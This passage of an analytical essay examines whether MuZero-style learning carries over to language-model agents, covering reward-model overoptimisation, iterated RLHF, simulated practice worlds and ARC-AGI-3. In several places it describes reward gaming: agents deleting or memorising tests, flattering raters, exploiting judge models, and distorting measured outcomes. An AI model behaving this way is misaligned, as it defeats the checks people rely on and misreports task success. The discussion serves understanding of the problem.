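where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation can't help unless there are more comparisons, and the returns from those diminish quickly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only 41%. In tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, √log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gains, although for the smallest proxy plain log M fitted about as well. Aouad and colleagues chose all their comparisons in advance, without looking at what an optimised policy produced.

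### Can fresh judgements keep up?

The best defence of learned rewards rests on that last restriction. Most of the failures above involve a reward model that stopped learning while the agent kept changing. MuZero's learned rules also needed continual correction from new games. A reward model that gets new judgements on the agent's latest behaviour might likewise be good enough without being right everywhere.

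Theory and experiment both give this view some support. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the true quality. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be added together.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested iterated RLHF over four rounds with small language models. After one round, policies that had moved very far from the original had negative true scores, but after four rounds the scores stayed positive even at large distances. The best results came from training each reward model on all the judgements so far and restarting the policy from the original. Policies that continued from an over-optimised predecessor had trouble recovering. Most methods improved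 little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

A reward model can sometimes be refreshed without collecting more human judgements. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to overrate answers containing apologies. The paper proposes updating the reward model using the policy's hidden states, which differ noticeably between normal answers and ones that exploit the reward. This may help detect exploitation, but the hidden states can't show what people want.

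Wolf and colleagues' result is good evidence that repeated judging can keep an agent close to its judges' standard. It doesn't show whether an agent can surpass its judges, because the judge was a gold model whose judgements were correct by definition. When MuZero's model made a false prediction, the game exposed the error even if no person understood the position. A reward model's mistake remains until a judge notices it, so a mistake that the judges share can persist through any number of rounds.

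Researchers could directly test whether refreshed human judgement can replace the score by using a game with a hidden score. Amateur Go players could compare moves and unfinished positions without learning who won, while researchers kept refreshing the reward model and privately tracked the agent's real results. They could then repeat the experiment with stronger and weaker judges. If the agent reached professional strength with amateur judges, that would be strong evidence that refreshed judgement can replace the score. If stronger judges produced stronger agents and weaker judges produced weaker ones, the agent would be using fresh comparisons to learn its judges' opinions about Go more accurately, including the wrong ones. The Enduro result doesn't settle the question, because anyone can see when one car passes another.

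## Whether the result carries over to language models and agents

People who cite MuZero when arguing about AI usually have language models in mind, and how much the result supports their arguments depends on what the language model is doing.

When a chatbot writes an essay, its state is the text so far and its action is the next word. If the text is "The cat" and the chatbot adds "sat", the text becomes "The cat sat". The chatbot doesn't need to learn these dynamics, and it could look ahead through any number of continuations without ever getting the resulting text wrong. But it has no rule for deciding which finished essay is better. MuZero learned the dynamics of its games but was given the reward, so it does not answer Karpathy's complaint about summaries and jokes.

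MuZero is more relevant to agents, meaning language models that act through software by clicking, searching, running commands or buying things. An agent can't predict from its own text what a website will do next.

| Part | MuZero playing Go | A language model shopping online |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The board and the opponent | The website |
| Dynamics | What each move does to the stones | How the site responds to each click or search |
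| Learned model | The dynamics function | The language model's own expectations, or a second model trained to predict pages |
| Search | Monte Carlo tree search | Written reasoning before acting, or several attempts compared |
| Simulator for practice | A program that runs the rules | A copy of the site that engineers can reset, if there is one |
| Reward | The result under the rules | Some judgement of whether it bought the right thing |

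All three claims in the closed-rules objection apply to the shopping agent. It has no rules to plan with, it may have nowhere to practise, and the site gives it no score. A web form can appear to go through without showing whether each box was filled in correctly. Some actions, such as deleting an item from a live website, are also impossible to undo.

### Agents that learn or simulate their environment

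The dynamics are again the easiest part to replace. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, taught agents about them without using any reward. They started from recordings of an expert doing each task. At each step, the agent also tried a few other actions and saw the results, such as an error message after entering an invalid date on a flight-booking site. In one version, the language model learned to predict these results before it learned to copy the expert. In the other, called self-reflection, the model wrote explanations of why the expert's action was better, then trained on them. For example, if the user wants a shirt for under $20, the expert might click on a blue one for $15 while the agent tries a red one for $30. The explanation might then be that the red shirt is over budget.

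Both versions beat plain imitation on all eight benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, a small Llama model (Meta's open model family) succeeded 47.3% of the time after imitation, 58.6% after learning to predict and 58.2% after self-reflection. An eighth of the expert recordings was enough to beat imitation trained on the full set.

These agents received no score, but the experts supplied the goal. For self-reflection, Zhang and colleagues prompted the model to explain why the expert's action was preferable, so if the experts had ignored budgets, the model would have had to invent reasons for overspending. They also trained agents further with ordinary reinforcement learning on three of the benchmarks, using the benchmarks' own measures of success as the reward. After this training, agents that had first learned from their own actions performed better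 than those that had first only imitated the experts.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, simulated the reward as well. In their system, DreamGym, an agent practises in a world simulated by another language model, called the experience model. Given the task, the history and some similar past episodes, the experience model reasons in words about what the agent's action would do. It then outputs the next page, as simplified text, and a reward, which is 1 if the agent has just completed the task and 0 otherwise. MuZero's dynamics function also outputs a next state and a reward. Chen and colleagues argue that the practice world needn't be realistic as long as actions have informative and consistent consequences, which is close to what Silver said about MuZero's "internal fiction".

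The table gives success rates for one of the models tested, an 8-billion-parameter Llama. ALFWorld is a set of household tasks, and WebArena consists of realistic websites that are hard to reset.

| Benchmark | 80,000 steps in the real environment | DreamGym only | DreamGym, then 5,000 real steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 65.0% | 63.9% | 75.0% |
| ALFWorld | 70.9% | 66.3% | 75.9% |
| WebArena | 6.1% | 9.1% | 9.7% |

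DreamGym's results bear on the simulation claim in a way that MuZero's couldn't, because its agents did most or all of their practice in a learned model, as Dreamer's policy does. MuZero planned with its learned model but practised in the real game. DreamGym's agents performed nearly as well as agents with 80,000 steps of real practice, and a little real practice afterwards put them ahead. On WebArena, however, every method failed most of the time.

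The reward in DreamGym came indirectly from the benchmarks. The experience model, a language model, learned from recordings of earlier agents, which included the rewards those agents had received under the benchmark designers' rules. It then estimated whether the new agent had succeeded, and that estimate served as the new agent's reward.

DreamGym also uses these opinions to choose what to practise. It looks for tasks where the reward varies most between attempts:

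V = (1/n) Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)²

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, r̄ is the average reward and n is the number of attempts. If an agent succeeds in 4 of 8 attempts, V is 0.25, the highest possible value. With 1 success it is 0.11, and with 0 or 8 it is 0. The system then generates harder variations of the high-scoring tasks, which keeps both successes and failures common, much as an equal opponent does in Go. But if the experience model wrongly marks half the attempts at a task as successes, that task would score as high as one the agent really completes half the time.

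Another approach has a language model write the simulator as a program. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave a model the rules of a game in English and recordings of a few games between random players. The model wrote Python functions for what each move does, which moves are legal, when the game ends and what reward each player gets. The team tested the program on every recorded move, and if it predicted the wrong board or reward, they sent the error back to the model to try again. They then used Monte Carlo tree search with the finished program to choose moves. This matched or beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves in nine of ten games, including games the team had invented so that no model could have seen them.

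Here the written rules and the recorded results supplied the reward, and the language model only translated the scoring rule into code, along with the other rules. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) uses smaller models to write similar programs, which also include a function for the payoffs at the end of a game. Code world models are weaker evidence than MuZero that rules are unnecessary, because somebody had to write the rules down.

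*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) concludes that passing every test on random games doesn't guarantee that a program is good enough to plan with. Random players may never reach a position where an unusual rule matters, though a strong player might reach one in every game. The reward function has the same problem, because if random players never win, no test checks the reward for winning.

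More general simulators are now appearing. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a single language model that simulates seven kinds of environment, among them search engines, command lines and Android phones. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) defines a language world model as one that draws its predicted observation ô from

p(o | d, h, a)

where d is a description of the environment, h is the history and a is the agent's action. This formula has no reward in it, so the same simulator can serve many tasks, but someone still has to provide a goal for each one.

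### Four sources of reward

An externally fixed reward is easy to arrange in Go because no move can change the scoring rule. A language-model agent often operates in the same environment as whatever judges it, so it helps to ask separately whether each source of reward is external, whether its standard is fixed, and whether the agent can influence it.

| Source | Outside the agent? | Fixed standard? | Can the agent influence it without doing the task well? |
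|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checker, such as tests for a program | Yes, if it runs separately | Yes, until someone rewrites it | Yes, if it can edit the checker or find cases that the checker misses |
| Model judge with written criteria | Yes, unless the judge is the agent itself | The criteria are fixed, but how the judge applies them can vary | Yes, by producing whatever the judge overrates |
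| Human ratings | Yes | No, since people differ and change their minds | Yes, by flattering or misleading the raters |
| Measured consequences, such as sales or heart rate | Yes | The formula can be, though its connection to the real goal may change | Yes, by changing the number in the wrong way |

Of the rewards used to train language models, automatic checkers come closest to the result of a Go game. But a set of tests is usually a file, and a coding agent that can write to that file can delete a difficult test. Engineers can prevent this by running the tests on a separate machine. Making the tests complete is harder. If the tests for a sorting program cover only three particular lists, a program that stores those three answers will pass, so the reward is wrong even though it is external and fixed. Computer-checked mathematics, where AI proved major results in 2026, is judged the way a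 game is, because a proof checker accepts or rejects every step by fixed rules.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report by the ARC Prize Foundation on a new test for AI, argues that current reasoning models can automate any field where they have enough background knowledge and get exact feedback on whether they are right. The report adds that building checkers to give this feedback is expensive. This suggests that progress will come first on tasks where checkers are cheap or where success earns enough to cover their cost, which may not be the tasks people care about most.

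Model judges can score essays or replies to customer complaints, which no simple program can do. A company might write down that a good reply should answer the question, admit uncertainty and stay polite. Even if that wording stays the same throughout training, the agent is trained on the judge's interpretation of it, and earlier experiments on learned rewards found that hard optimisation can exploit the difference between the two. Written criteria are also less exact than the rules of Go, because two judges can apply "stay polite" differently without either making a mistake, whereas a Go player who disagrees with the count can redo it and get the same answer.

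When humans rate the output, the agent can influence its judge directly. Everything a chatbot writes is addressed to someone who may be about to rate it, whereas no move in Go can make the scoring more lenient.

Measured consequences are more objective in one way, since a shop's takings don't depend on anyone's opinion of the agent. But the agent is supposed to influence the measurement, so what matters is how it does so. A fitness assistant that trains on step counts could persuade its user to walk more, or it could suggest attaching the phone to the dog. The count would be equally accurate in both cases. Consequences can also arrive far too late to learn from. It may take forty years to find out whether a pension plan was a good one, which is much longer than the delay in Skiing.

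### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. One of their examples is an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect many, it might have to learn to recognise them, understand the tides, use vehicles and persuade people to help. Maximising even a simple, silly reward can therefore require a lot of intelligence.

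This fits Go well as an account of where ability comes from. But the pebble example also shows that the hypothesis concerns how capable an agent becomes, and an agent can be brilliant at collecting pebbles without being a useful assistant. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (2022) that a single number can't adequately represent several conflicting goals, and that agents which maximise one carry unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour. They favour rewards made up of several numbers, which would help with some goals that a single Markov reward can't express, although each number would still need a source.

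Silver and Sutton took up that question in their 2025 essay on the era of experience. They date the era from AlphaProof, a DeepMind system. According to TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, AlphaProof earned a medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad after training by continual interaction with a formal proving system. Because that system's verdicts are as clear as the result of a Go game, AlphaProof is limited evidence about tasks without a checker.

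For such tasks, they propose rewards grounded in measurements of the world and adjusted by users. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a critical blog post, describes the proposal as having two levels. The upper level represents what people want, and the lower level is a reward function that selects and combines measurements. For example, a user might ask to get fitter, and the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user later complained of exhaustion, the system would change the combination. A little human guidance could then direct a lot of learning, because the measurements keep arriving even when the user gives no feedback.

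This is an advantage over asking people to rate everything, but according to the post, the essay doesn't explain how to choose the measurements or what to do when they conflict. Suppose the fitness user starts getting up at five to go walking. They walk more but sleep less, and no sensor can determine whether the exchange was worth it, though the user perhaps can after a few weeks.

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that powerful future AI may consist of reinforcement learning agents that have more in common with MuZero than with today's language models. But he strongly disagrees that anyone knows, even in outline, how to make such agents follow human commands or care about human welfare. In a follow-up, *Foom & Doom 2*, he predicts that problems with specifying goals will become serious again, because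 engineers write reinforcement learning reward functions in code, not natural language. He also warns about goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach.

Silver and Sutton's best reply is probably that users would keep correcting the reward. That is reasonable when mistakes are visible and reversible, as with an exhausting fitness plan. It is less reassuring if the agent can influence what the user notices, and a capable agent trained partly on the user's approval has a reason to do so. Byrnes therefore has the stronger argument so far on the choice of reward. Silver and Sutton have described a sensible kind of mechanism, but their evidence that agents can surpass people comes from tasks that did not need such a mechanism.

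Silver is now trying to build such agents. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*). *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, describes the plan from the point of view of Sequoia, a venture capital firm that invested in the company. The company wants to build a "superlearner" that starts without human data and discovers all knowledge from its own experience in "a world built to teach it". Huang and Lin compare this with the step from AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero, which stopped using human games and became stronger.

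The comparison leaves out the scoring rule, which AlphaGo Zero kept. Ineffable doesn't appear to have explained publicly what its agents' rewards will be or who will choose them. Choosing rewards may be harder for Ineffable than for companies that start from human text. A language model's training text includes many descriptions of what people want when they go shopping, so a crude reward can build on that knowledge. An agent trained without human data can learn what people want only from its reward or its environment.

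Paul Christiano, who led the work on training Atari agents from human comparisons, argued in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) that machine learning makes people better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, and that these goals can crowd out what people care about. For example, it is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime. If he is right, the boat in CoastRunners is a better guide to the problem than Go is. More capable agents make the problem worse because they can find flaws in a score that weaker agents would miss.

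### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a test described in the ARC Prize Foundation's report, comes close to giving an agent neither rules nor a goal. Its original puzzle games use a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and in some games can click on a square. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. The designers also left out letters, numbers and familiar conventions such as green for "go".

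The player does receive feedback on its progress. According to ARC Prize's technical documentation page *Execute simple action 3*, each action returns the next picture, a list of available actions, the number of levels completed, the number needed to win, and whether the game is won, lost or still going. The standard prompt also includes the line "Your goal is to win." The model never sees its official score, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains, but it is shown which level it has reached. The player therefore receives something very like a reward of 1 per level, which the game's code computes from a condition the player can't alter.

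The designers also made sure that this reward wasn't too rare. The first level of each game is an introduction easy enough for random play to sometimes solve, with a probability of 1 in 355 in one game. Later levels had to remain unsolved after up to a million random moves in testing. A player who gets through the first level has seen one example of success and can guess what to try next. Straka and colleagues did something similar in Generals.io by starting the two generals close together.

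The official score measures how efficiently a player learns. For each completed level, it is

(h / a)²

up to a cap, where h is the number of actions in a typical good human attempt and a is the number the AI used. If h is 10 and the AI takes 20, it scores 25%. Later levels count for more.

When the test came out in spring 2026, the highest-scoring of the leading models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI found that much of the model's difficulty came from the software connecting it to the games, which discarded its private reasoning after every move. On the easier public games, keeping the reasoning and summarising old history instead of deleting it raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48% on those games.

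The next model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the second set-up, at a different reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

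Astra worked out each game's dynamics as it played and kept notes on them in its own compact notation. In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let it write and run code. For a maze full of guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat, and then a model of the guards' patrols and a script that checked its predictions against what it saw. Astra built usable models of unfamiliar games within a single session, whereas MuZero needed a huge number of games to learn a model of one. This is even stronger evidence than MuZero's results against the claim that an agent needs to be given the rules to look ahead.

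This result is weaker evidence that an agent can discover its own goal. Astra had to work out which arrangement of squares would complete a level, which is a considerable achievement. But the level counter went up after each success, and Astra already knew from its prompt and from human writing about games that completing levels is good. An agent without that background would see only that a number had gone up. ARC Prize also cautions that the games have deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals, so they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

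### The game analogy with MuZero added

With MuZero and these newer results included, the game analogy becomes:

1. Game programs that trained on the outcomes of their own play surpassed the best humans, and MuZero did so without using the rules to plan.
2. They could do this because the outcomes still ranked good play above bad play when the play was better than any human's, and because they had enough practice.
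3. Many tasks outside games have outcomes that are just as reliable.
4. Agents can get enough practice at those tasks.
5. So AI systems trained on outcomes can surpass humans at those tasks.

MuZero strengthens the opening premise. Someone can no longer dismiss the game results by saying that the programs planned with perfect rules.

The premise about practice has partial support. EfficientZero reached roughly human level with only two hours of play per game, and DreamGym replaced most real practice with simulated practice, but neither far exceeded human performance this way. For work on a computer, engineers can often run many copies of the environment at once. Extensive practice is much harder to arrange in surgery or diplomacy.

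The premise that most needs support is that success can be measured as reliably in many other tasks as it can in games. This is true of formal proofs and nearly true of programs with thorough tests. For essays, advice and most decisions about other people, the available rewards are judgements or measurements on which an agent can score well without doing what anyone wanted. MuZero's experiments don't test the premise, because the game supplied the reward in all of them. A supporter of the analogy has to show, for each kind of task, that the proposed reward would still be right after an agent had spent a long time trying to maximise it.

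Perhaps a model that trains on mathematics, programming and other checkable work will also become good at uncheckable work, in which case the analogy with MuZero wouldn't require a reliable reward for every task. Language models played the private ARC-AGI-3 games well without first training on the outcomes of those particular games, so skill can carry over from one task to another. But this is limited evidence for transfer to uncheckable work. Although the private games are deliberately unlike the public ones, developers could still train on large numbers of similar puzzles, and the games' results are themselves checkable.

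A more direct test would train a model with rewards only from checkable tasks, then give it work whose quality becomes clear much later, such as planning a patient's rehabilitation after a stroke. Researchers could compare its plans with experienced therapists' plans by measuring how well the patients were walking and living a year later. If the model's patients did better, the skill it learned on checkable tasks would have carried over to a task it had not been rewarded for. The researchers would still have to decide what counts as a good recovery.
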